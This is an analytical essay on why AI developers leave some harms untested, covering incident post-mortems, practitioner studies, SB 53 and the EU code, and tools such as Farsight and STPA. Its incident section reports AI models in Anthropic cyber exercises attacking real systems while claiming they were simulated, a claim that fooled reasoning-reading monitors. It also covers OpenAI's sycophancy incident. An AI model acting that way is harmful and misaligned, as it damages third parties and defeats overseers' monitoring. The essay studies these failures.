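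Admissions that make a company look worse are more credible, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent testers whose unease it had overruled. It also disclosed much more in this account than in its first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had pointed out that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. The programmer Willison (2025) called that first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Outside criticism may have helped prompt the extra detail, though OpenAI might have been preparing it anyway.

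Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to model misalignment. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It also listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's breach at Hugging Face, most of which made Anthropic look better.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that its models had been reckless and biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company regretted drawing firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. A later trial found the same weakness in its monitoring programs. Those that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim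 that nothing was real.

The revised account is better evidence because it rests on more methods and makes Anthropic's main product look worse. But the company still has an interest in it, since it also cites the incidents to support its view that the industry should slow the development of advanced AI. The July account would have misled anyone who used it to study the company's assumptions, which is a good reason not to rely on the first explanation after an incident.

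AISI doesn't sell models, but it has a reputation to protect too. It described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" in the report on its own incident.

### What can investigations show that interviews cannot?

In most of the interview studies, developers described their beliefs and researchers had to guess how those beliefs affected testing. Investigators can trace a particular decision from the available tests to the result. OpenAI's post-mortem, for example, shows which evidence the company acted on when testers' judgement and users' approval conflicted. A developer asked in an interview whether expert judgement matters would very probably say yes, and some of OpenAI's managers might have said the same a week before the launch.

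Investigators can also find assumptions that nobody would defend. Uber's engineers would surely have agreed, if asked, that people sometimes cross the road away from a crosswalk, but their software gave such pedestrians no goal. Unlike Bill, who had a theory about his thermostat without knowing it, the engineers presumably knew that the assumption in their software was false. It may have been a temporary simplification in an unfinished system. Investigators can't tell from the code alone whether the engineers believed the assumption, forgot about it or meant to fix it later.

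Interviews are equally poor at revealing when a sincere belief is false. If somebody had asked Anthropic's evaluators in June 2026 whether their exercises could reach the internet, they would have said no, and a careful researcher would have recorded the isolation as a sensible safety precaution. Anthropic began to learn otherwise only when it searched about 141,000 test records, and it started that search only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

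Incident investigations are a poor guide to how common an assumption is, because they study teams whose tests failed. There is no comparable report on the many teams that might have trusted their operators as Uber did but never had a serious crash. Interviews and surveys can include those teams, whether they avoided a crash through care or luck.

The two kinds of evidence would be most useful together. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Under the agreement, METR has wide access to records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. METR's investigators could ask the people who ran the exercises why they thought the connection was closed, and check the answers against what they wrote at the time.

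## Are beliefs the cause of the gaps, or do money, tools and law decide?

Anthropic could easily have afforded to check whether its cybersecurity exercises were connected to the internet, so a mistaken belief probably best explains why nobody did. Most missing tests are harder to explain. A team that never measured whether its chatbot made people lonelier may have thought this harm unlikely, but it may also have lacked the money, the method or any reason to think its managers would want to know.

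### Six reasons for a missing test

One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask what would happen if only a team's beliefs changed. Suppose the team behind a companion chatbot becomes convinced that the product leads some lonely users to withdraw from their friends, while the team's budget, tools, managers and legal duties stay the same.

| Why nobody tested for the harm | What should happen if only the team's beliefs change |
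|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | The team adds a test |
| The team judged it minor | The team adds a test, perhaps in place of another |
| No instrument existed | No test, unless the team can build an instrument |
| Nobody owned the problem | No test, unless somebody volunteers |
| Testing cost too much | No test, or a cheaper and weaker one |
| No rule required it | No test, unless the team will act without being forced |

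If the team had overlooked the harm or thought it minor, convincing them that it is serious should lead to a test fairly quickly. But a team that lacked a method, a budget, someone responsible for the test or a rule requiring it could be fully convinced and still release the chatbot untested.

These explanations overlap, especially beliefs and money. "Too expensive" usually means too expensive for what the test is likely to achieve. If following 200 users for three months costs $100,000, a manager who expects to find nothing will refuse, but one who expects to find dozens of people in trouble may well pay. So a shortage of money can partly reflect the beliefs of whoever controls the budget. But a manager may also believe in the harm and refuse anyway because users would suffer it and the company wouldn't, and a folk theory doesn't explain that refusal.

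### People who care but don't test

Many practitioners already believe AI can cause harm and still don't test for it. The Finnish developers could imagine social harms but had no method for dealing with them. About half of the surveyed designers said their teams discussed harm only occasionally or never, and developers at IBM often put off reducing risks because of the cost.

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 practitioner studies shows the same thing on a larger scale. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who hadn't considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and a few who thought their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, practitioners usually recognise these issues as important. Yet more than 120 of the papers, from all years, mention that companies give work on these issues lower priority than other AI development. If ignorance were the main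 obstacle, such complaints should have become much rarer as awareness grew.

But testing increased over the same period. Many practitioners in the early studies had never tested for fairness, whereas many in studies published after 2023 described established procedures for it. Greater awareness may have helped, but software toolkits, specialist jobs and company policies spread at the same time. The review can't separate these causes, partly because only two of its 161 papers reported controlled experiments.

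Privacy is harder to explain if beliefs decide which risks get tested. Practitioners ranked it first in all four surveys that compared principles, and the law supports that priority. But when Reuel and colleagues scored developers' launch reports from 0 to 3, the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 0 on privacy, and the next quarter's 11 models averaged 0.64. They attribute the lack of privacy reporting to the absence of reliable methods.

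Other explanations are possible. Companies may run privacy tests without publishing them. Practitioners who rank privacy first may also be thinking of guarding customer databases rather than checking whether a model repeats personal details from its training data. Even so, caring about a value evidently doesn't guarantee a published test for it.

### "Whose job is this?"

Incentives inside companies could explain why people who care about a harm don't test for it. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people whose work involved the responsible use of AI, at 19 organisations, in late 2019. Most described employers that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the threat of regulation. One interviewee who raised the problem of unfair algorithms at work kept facing the question "Whose job is this?"

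Employers most commonly judged these people on work that brought in revenue. Some had to describe their work in terms of clicks or new users, which were poor measures of it. Eleven of the 26 worked on responsible AI in their own time, and many volunteers on one team had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews.

The interviewees already believed that AI could do harm, so their ignorance can't explain the obstacles they met, though their managers' beliefs might. People in their position may also be inclined to blame their employers, and the interviews are seven years old. But a developer whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed in 2025 gave a similar account, saying that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

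*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that companies design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible. It attributes this to incentives "rather than individual incompetence". This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

Rakova and colleagues also found evidence that beliefs matter. At several organisations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to be released, without any funding, and their results persuaded their organisations to set up and fund full-time teams. Relying on volunteers is fragile, though, because some of them put their careers at risk.

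### How much do money and tools explain?

If money were the main constraint, richer organisations should test much more, and there is some evidence that they do. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding that fewer than half of organisations monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that only 9% of small firms do. But small firms may use AI for less risky purposes, and monitoring a system in use is different from testing it before release.

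Other evidence suggests that money doesn't fully explain the gaps. In the scores from Reuel and colleagues, industry and non-profit developers' reports both averaged 0.56, while university reports averaged 0.77. However, these scores measure reporting, and a company has more reason than a university to keep an embarrassing result private. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of 19 practitioners who evaluate products built on language models, found that a five-person startup and a large enterprise had similar trouble deciding what to measure and how to act on the results. The study didn't compare organisations systematically, but it suggests that a bigger budget doesn't solve these problems by itself.

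The lack of a benchmark also may not stop a company from looking for a risk. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on red teaming, usage records and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. A company with no suitable benchmark for loneliness could still look for signs of it in its own records.

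Measuring a psychological harm well is much harder. One of the five had built a mental-health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists "struggled to identify harm" in their own field. They agreed only after several group discussions and repeated rounds of labelling. In cases like this, a team has no way to measure the harm partly because experts disagree about what it is, so better software won't be enough.

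### Can a missing test change the belief?

Causation may also run the other way. People may come to see a harm as minor because they can't measure it or because nobody pays them to look for it.

A team's tests can produce its beliefs about harm. If the companion chatbot's team had an automatic test for toxic language but none for dependence, it would see a toxicity score every week and fix whatever raised it. New colleagues would learn that a "safe" release is one with a low toxicity score. A researcher who interviewed the team a year later would find a shared belief that harm means toxic output, and might wrongly conclude that the belief had determined the tests.

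*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for cases in which people treat results from a narrow test as evidence that a system is safe more generally. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't measure how often this happens. Rakova and colleagues come closer to direct evidence, since their interviewees said that time pressure led people to concentrate on short-term goals that were easier to measure. But people can neglect a harm at work and still believe it is real.

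There is better evidence that laws and company policies shape beliefs. Deng and colleagues found that European practitioners often traced their familiarity with privacy and security to the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. In Britain and the United States, many first realised that responsible AI mattered when their company introduced a policy on it or when it became a public issue. So a rule can make people take a harm more seriously. Reverse causation also requires that people take a harm less seriously when there is no rule or measure, and there is much less evidence for that.

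Some people resist the effect. Developers almost never report on the working conditions of data workers and content moderators, yet Reuel and colleagues interviewed one person who said the subject deserved more attention and another who called it "of the highest importance".

Beliefs and testing could influence each other. A team that thinks a harm is minor doesn't test for it, so it gets no evidence that could change its mind. A cheap testing tool or a legal duty to test might then change the team's beliefs as effectively as an argument would.

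### What American law counts as catastrophe

A law that requires companies to assess risks has to define those risks, and in doing so it writes a theory of harm into companies' duties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to summarise their assessments of it when they release a model. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

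- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. *S. 8828*, the State Senate bill that rewrote the act, adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

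The number 50 has no special scientific meaning. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the limit at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original act also used 100, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The limit of 50 is still far below the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so an accident that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under the law but not severe under that framework.

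The single-incident requirement probably excludes more than the numerical threshold does. Suppose a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 users in 60 separate conversations. The deaths would exceed the threshold, but not in a single incident, and the chatbot would probably not have done any of the three listed things. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected a million applicants would also be excluded. So would most of the fraud in the incident databases, because a criminal usually directs the model and the losses are far below $1 billion.

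The law is broader than this in some respects. It requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, not that it cause the harm directly. Developers must also report certain incidents well below the catastrophic level, including any loss of control over a frontier model that injures even one person.

Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Catastrophic risk" isn't on that list, so the state has planned for changes in which companies and models the law covers, but not in what counts as a catastrophe. From 2028, New York's oversight office can recommend changes to any part of that state's act in its annual reports.

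SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophe doesn't imply that other harms are unimportant, since legislators can reasonably deal with them in other laws. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that California's governor signed or vetoed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects including companion chatbots, automated decisions, data privacy and deepfakes. But a safety team that spends its year preparing the assessments SB 53 requires might start to think of safety in terms of catastrophe, much as European practitioners came to associate responsible AI with privacy.

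### The longer European list

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to meet their legal duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers the most advanced general-purpose models and names four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess these four and are also expected to look for others.

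The chapter's examples for that wider search include risks to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes. Loneliness therefore has a place on the initial list, but it may not stay there, because a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A company could argue that loneliness fails the first condition, since even a mediocre chatbot can keep a lonely user talking. Slowness wouldn't disqualify it, because under the chapter, speed can help make a risk systemic but isn't essential.

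A rule can also secure resources for testing. The code says evaluation teams should have enough staff, computing power and time, and the chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. But that is only about four weeks, and a company that treated this minimum as the norm would be unlikely to detect a gradual withdrawal from friends.

Requirements don't always lead to good tests. OpenAI, for example, still has no settled test for manipulation. Deng and colleagues describe a similar problem in finance, human resources and healthcare, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already applied. Organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the expertise to do it.

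### A plan to study practitioners' assumptions

De Miguel Velazquez, a researcher at King's College London, has proposed directly studying how practitioners' assumptions shape safety evaluations. The idea came from teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation. Some practitioners there worried mainly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, while others thought overreliance and bias were more pressing. The two groups' views often echoed opposing stories in the media.

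In a 2025 proposal, De Miguel Velazquez plans to survey practitioners online and interview some of them for 45 to 60 minutes about their experiences of AI harms, their organisations' norms and the media. She would then analyse the language they use. The paper contains no results, although its abstract describes the survey and interviews in the present tense.

The study could help establish which folk theories practitioners hold and where they got them. It would be less useful for deciding whether those theories cause gaps in testing, because the plan doesn't compare teams that have different beliefs but the same resources. For example, someone who never mentions loneliness in an interview may also work for a company that wouldn't pay to test for it, so the interview alone couldn't show whether belief or budget explains the missing test.

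### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one cause at a time. They might recruit small teams of practitioners and ask each to test the same companion chatbot before an imaginary launch.

1. Several weeks beforehand, the researchers ask every participant how such a chatbot might hurt people and how serious each harm would be. Asking early makes it less likely that the questions themselves will put loneliness on the team's list.
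2. They randomly choose half of the teams to receive a briefing about users who became dependent on chatbots. The other teams get a briefing of the same length on an unrelated subject.
3. In a separate random draw, half of the teams get an instrument, such as a loneliness questionnaire and three months of answers from the chatbot's users. A third draw gives half of the teams twice the budget.
4. The researchers count the tests that each team actually runs. People who don't know which team received what decide whether each test concerns dependence.

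Suppose, leaving the budget aside, that these percentages of teams tested for dependence:

| | No instrument | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated briefing | 5% | 10% |
| Briefing on dependence | 10% | 50% |

The briefing alone would raise the share by 5 percentage points, and so would the instrument alone. Together they would raise it by 45 points, 35 more than the sum of their separate effects. Most of the improvement would then require both changes, so it would make little sense to ask what percentage of the gap beliefs explain. If the briefing instead raised the share to 50% with or without the instrument, beliefs would be the main obstacle, at least under these conditions.

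Smaller effects take more teams to detect. By the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 20 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 50%, and more than 400 in each group for a rise from 5% to 10%. A small experiment that found no effect of beliefs would therefore be weak evidence that they don't matter.

The same experiment could test for reverse causation if the researchers repeated their initial questions at the end. If only the teams without an instrument came to rate dependence as less serious, the lack of an instrument would be the likely cause, because the instruments would have been assigned at random.

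An imaginary launch leaves out much of what Rakova's interviewees complained about, because no one's bonus or promotion depends on it. A large company could run a more realistic experiment by introducing a new instrument to its product teams in random order over a year. It would record the teams' beliefs beforehand and count the tests in its own records. In randomly chosen teams, it could also make one person responsible for the product's effects on users. The company would have to let the researchers publish the results even if they showed that its teams had known about a harm and hadn't tested for it.

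## Can engineers' views of harm be broadened, and does testing then change?

Several research teams have given practitioners a tool, a set of stories or a procedure for thinking about harm, then looked at whether the practitioners named more harms. The teams rarely checked which tests anyone ran afterwards.

### Warnings while a developer writes a prompt

By 2024, people could build an application by writing prompts for a language model, and many did so without considering harm. For *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who had written such prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing them, compared with none of the six without it.

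The researchers built Farsight, a tool that displays a warning symbol beside the prompt. Developers who click the symbol see news reports about related incidents and a language model's suggestions of how people might use the application, whom it might affect and how it might hurt them. The full version also has a branching diagram where developers can explore and edit the suggestions, which Farsight Lite leaves out.

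Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 42 Google employees. Each participant first had ten minutes to list harms that an email summariser might cause. They then did the same for a program that detects toxic text, with help from Farsight, Farsight Lite or a document that combined Microsoft's guide to anticipating harm with a published taxonomy. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser without help. The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to each kind of help. (There were six conditions in all, because some participants also tried a second kind of help at the end.)

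People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms for the article summariser than for the email summariser. Those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the document listed 0.14 fewer. No group practised without help, so practice may explain part of the increase. Wang and colleagues also suspected that the document had tired some people out, so fatigue may explain part of the difference between the groups.

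Participants also changed where they started looking for harm. At first, most started with ways the feature could fail, such as a wrong summary, which is close to the belief that harm begins with a model error. After any of the three kinds of help, more of them started with who would use the feature and why. Farsight had the strongest effect on whether people considered knock-on harms and harms from the product working as intended, such as students using it to cheat. One participant described moving from "protecting the AI company" to thinking about its users.

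To find out whether the longer lists were any better, seven people with experience of responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, rated the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms from all the exercises. Three of them rated each harm without knowing which tool the participant had used. The average ratings didn't change significantly, which suggests that the extra harms were about as likely and severe as the others. But the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three raters gave severities of 1, 3 and 4 out of 4 to one participant's suggestion that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality.

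The disagreement also makes it harder to choose tests from a longer list. If even specialists can't agree on how severe hazards are, adding ten more may only make the ranking more arbitrary.

The Farsight study measured participants' awareness of harms within minutes of their using the tool. Some volunteered remedies such as human review, and one said they would reconsider whether to continue with the feature, but these were at most intentions. Another participant warned that people have an "empathy quota", so warnings they can't act on may displace more useful work.

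### Does a language model's list bring in its own assumptions?

A developer who accepts a model's list of harms may be replacing their own unchecked assumptions with the model's. For a maths tutoring app, Farsight sometimes suggested that students who didn't use the app might feel left behind. Some participants considered this important, while others objected to counting harms to people who never used the product. Farsight also suggested that fraudsters might use the app to explain complex investments to their victims, which some participants found interesting and others far-fetched.

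Participants consider the suggestions they reject, but they're less likely to notice what the model leaves out. Several participants adopted Farsight's way of organising the problem, and one planned to keep working through uses, then affected people, then harms. If a whole company did this, its teams might come to overlook the same harms.

There is some evidence that language models describe some harms more often than others. When Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, used a single prompt to ask a language model for stories about AI harm, the stories were often generic and relied on familiar examples of racial and gender bias. They got more variety by specifying types of harm and unexpected victims in advance. But they took the types from work on fairness, so the stories also reflected their own assumptions. For example, their system could write a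 very surprising story about a companion chatbot but would probably never mention loneliness.

A sensible precaution is for a team to write its own list first, so that it can see what the model added or missed.

### Stories for people who think it doesn't apply to them

Nahar and colleagues wanted to reach practitioners who had no interest in responsible AI. In 2023 they observed a technology organisation whose governance staff had prepared templates, training and personal coaching. The data scientists mostly ignored these or did the minimum. When asked about a project, one immediately replied that it raised no responsible AI concerns. The researchers suspected that news coverage had taught people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so anyone whose data included neither felt excused from considering it.

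They therefore had a language model write "sticky stories" about each practitioner's own system. The stories were meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In their opening example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and the lift eventually breaks down with him inside.

In the experiment, 29 practitioners looked for two kinds of fairness harm in their own projects. They all did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them either sticky stories or ordinary stories of similar length generated from a simple prompt.

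| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The extra time is hard to interpret because people may spend longer on a story that confuses them. The new categories are better evidence that the stories broadened people's views. The effect was large compared with that of ordinary stories, though it amounted to about one more category per person. The few participants who already championed responsible AI did about equally well with either kind of story.

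However, the stories are fictional, and the system picks the most severe. The language model that wrote the stories also judged them. It rated 99% of the sticky stories severe and 78% surprising, compared with 68% and 35% of the ordinary ones, but it rated the sticky stories somewhat less relevant. A vivid story might persuade a team to test for a dramatic accident that will almost certainly never happen instead of a dull problem that affects users every day. The experiment couldn't detect this because it counted kinds of harm and didn't assess how likely they were.

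Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants to ask what they had done since. Nine replied. All six who had read sticky stories described changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, one had changed nothing and one had plans for the future.

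One of the six, who worked on code generation, said of responsible AI at the start, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest." This participant found no harms in the first task, but after reading the stories conceded that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't speak English. In the follow-up, the participant reported running safety checks on data before using it for training.

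This is the closest that any of these experiments came to measuring tests actually run. But the researchers relied on self-reports, and people who had done something had more reason to reply than the 16 who didn't reply. Most of the reported changes concerned data and safeguards rather than evaluations of a finished system. The study is therefore good evidence about awareness, weaker evidence about intentions, and very weak evidence about testing.

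### Two ways to analyse one chatbot

Safety engineers find hazards by following procedures rather than relying on inspiration. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) proposed two of these procedures for machine learning.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system. For each part, engineers list what it should do, how it could fail, and what the effect and cause would be. They then score the failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and, in standard practice, for how hard it would be to detect in time. Multiplying the three gives a "risk priority number", and the team deals with the highest numbers first. The team behind a companion chatbot might produce this:

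| Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses a suicidal message phrased as a joke | No help for the user | 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 |
| Reply gives the wrong dose of a medicine | Poisoning | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Memory reveals one user's secrets to another | Loss of privacy | 7 | 2 | 5 | 70 |

These are all worth testing for, and all of them begin when something breaks.

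System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is newer. Its developers wanted to catch accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. An analyst works backwards from the harm in four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent. For the chatbot, these might be the user's life, health, privacy and friendships.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. The company trains the chatbot, the chatbot influences the user, and the company sees the user's ratings and the length of each conversation.
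3. Look for control actions that could be unsafe because they are missing, wrong in the circumstances, badly timed, or too long or short. The chatbot might encourage someone to keep talking after four hours, or the company might train it to prolong conversations.
4. Work out why this would happen. The company receives no information about users' lives outside the app, so a user who gives up seeing friends to chat all evening looks like a satisfied customer.

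This analysis finds the lonely user, whom the FMEA missed. It also suggests a test, in which the company asks users about their contact with friends as well as measuring how long they chat. STPA can also find the missed suicidal message, as a case where the chatbot fails to offer help. An FMEA might find loneliness too, but only if somebody listed "leave the user's friendships intact" as one of the chatbot's functions.

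STPA still depends on what the team believes. If nobody puts friendship on the list of losses, the analyst will notice dependence only where it threatens something else on the list, such as health. The method can broaden a team's ideas about how harm happens, but does less to broaden its ideas about what counts as harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) tries to fix this by defining losses to include discriminatory service, harmful portrayals of groups and political polarisation as well as bodily harm.

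### Would developers use these methods?

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies, all of whom already worked on social and ethical risks, about two safety engineering methods: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The researchers explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it for about ten. The practitioners liked having a structure but thought FMEA paid too little attention to the people around a system. They thought STPA handled this better but was less familiar and would require more training. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Some practitioners doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list all the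 ways people will use it.

The interviewees were specialists in harm giving their first impressions of the methods, and nobody in the study analysed a product. The interviews therefore don't show whether the methods would broaden an ordinary engineer's views or lead to different tests.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further and carried out STPA on three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the method could reveal hazards that build up from several separate problems, and could link a harm to the people able to prevent it. But the analysis took a lot of work. For the insulin controller, the lead researcher met monthly for eight months with two machine-learning researchers, one of whom developed algorithms for insulin injection. The study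 shows what analysts can find when they take this much care, but it doesn't show that a product team would find the same hazards or test for them.

*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) drew on eight interviews and found that formal hazard analysis was mostly confined to regulated industries. One interviewee had invented a method and tried it at a company, which appreciated the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Another said that colleagues left a designer out of conversations about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A designer may know more than anyone else on the team about how people use the product, so a team that excludes one could follow every step of STPA and still misunderstand its users.

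Language models might reduce the effort that hazard analysis takes. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT carry out STPA on an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT could outperform human experts with careful guidance, but was too unreliable to work alone and tended to give less comprehensive results. Models have improved enormously since then, but a better model doesn't remove every problem. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and identifies hazards in the software around the model. For example, somebody could steer the analysis away from a danger by tampering with the description of a system.

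### Asking people outside the company

A company can bring in testers with different knowledge instead of trying to change what its engineers know. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three public red-teaming exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with government partners in 2024. They argue that in-house teams are often too uniform and tend to use the developer's categories of harm rather than those that users would choose.

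Any adult living in the United States could join the first exercise, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The organisers had already decided what counted as a failure, so the volunteers could choose only how to cause one. Opening a test to the public in this way probably produces more varied attacks without adding much to the list of harms being tested for.

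For the second exercise, the organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers from the first and had them test office software at a security conference. They had shown they were good at breaking models, which doesn't make them typical users. They looked for six published categories of risk, and the organisers also asked them to assess how useful the categories were.

The third exercise, with Singapore's media regulator, covered cultural bias in nine countries. Local knowledge matters more here, since a tester from elsewhere may not recognise a stereotype. Kennedy and colleagues report that the results were useful for building new benchmarks, so the exercise may have had a lasting effect on testing. All three exercises involved running tests, unlike the studies of Farsight and hazard analysis. But Kennedy and colleagues don't report how many harms the volunteers found that in-house teams had missed.

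Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, also argue that experts can view harm too narrowly and that laypeople may notice everyday consequences experts overlook. They asked 251 people and a language model to read short scenarios about biased AI in medical diagnosis and hiring, then choose the harms that might follow. When a system's training data left some groups out, 60% of the responses about patients mentioned worse health or well-being, while 58% of those about job applicants mentioned lost opportunities. Respondents also often expected that building such systems would affect the developers' own well-being.

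Respondents associated the same technical fault with different harms in different settings, which a developer of a general-purpose model could easily forget. The study didn't compare laypeople with experts, so it doesn't establish that laypeople see more. Respondents also chose from a published list of harms, and each scenario received only about 16 responses. Like the Farsight study, this one measured awareness and didn't track whether testing changed.

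The interviews by Harvey and colleagues give better evidence that outsiders notice different harms. Educators raised four concerns about classroom AI that no provider had mentioned unprompted. They saw teachers' workload and pupils' social development every day, so they didn't need a special method to think of either. Even experts can find harm hard to identify, though, as the psychiatrists did in a mental-health benchmark.

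### Easy to use or effective?

Evidence about testing is often lacking in this field. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications on 27 tools, including fairness software, documentation templates and workshop guides. Most evaluations concerned usability, or how easily people could use the tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, or whether using the tool caused the change its makers wanted.

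Researchers typically watched one person use a tool in an artificial setting. In one study, participants reviewed an analysis supposedly written by a colleague and had to imagine that they made their team's decisions. In a real company, the person who discovers a problem often has to persuade a manager to spend money on it, so a tool that works well in a study can still achieve nothing there.

Usability may even conflict with effectiveness. Many of these tools are meant to interrupt people's usual way of working, so a tool that fits into a busy schedule may fit because it requires very little of them. Participants found Farsight easier to use than the document, but a tool that made them postpone a launch would presumably get worse ratings, even though it might prevent more harm.

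Berman and colleagues chose tools for variety, so their figures don't describe all such tools. They collected the tools in late 2022, before Farsight and sticky stories existed. Both later studies tested more than usability, because they randomly assigned people to different kinds of help and counted the harms those people found. Neither observed a team planning its tests. The review mentions two likely reasons: tool developers have few resources, and companies rarely let researchers watch their employees at work. Lack of awareness is a much less likely reason, at least for Farsight, because Madaio worked on both that tool and the review.

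So far, the clearest changes in testing have come after incidents rather than from any of these tools, as when OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy. Incidents also bring bad publicity and pressure from regulators, so they don't show that changing engineers' beliefs would have been enough. Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education, where researchers compare the results of pupils who follow a new curriculum with those of similar pupils who don't. A similar study of a tool like Farsight would compare the tests that teams run, rather than the number of harms an engineer can list ten minutes later.
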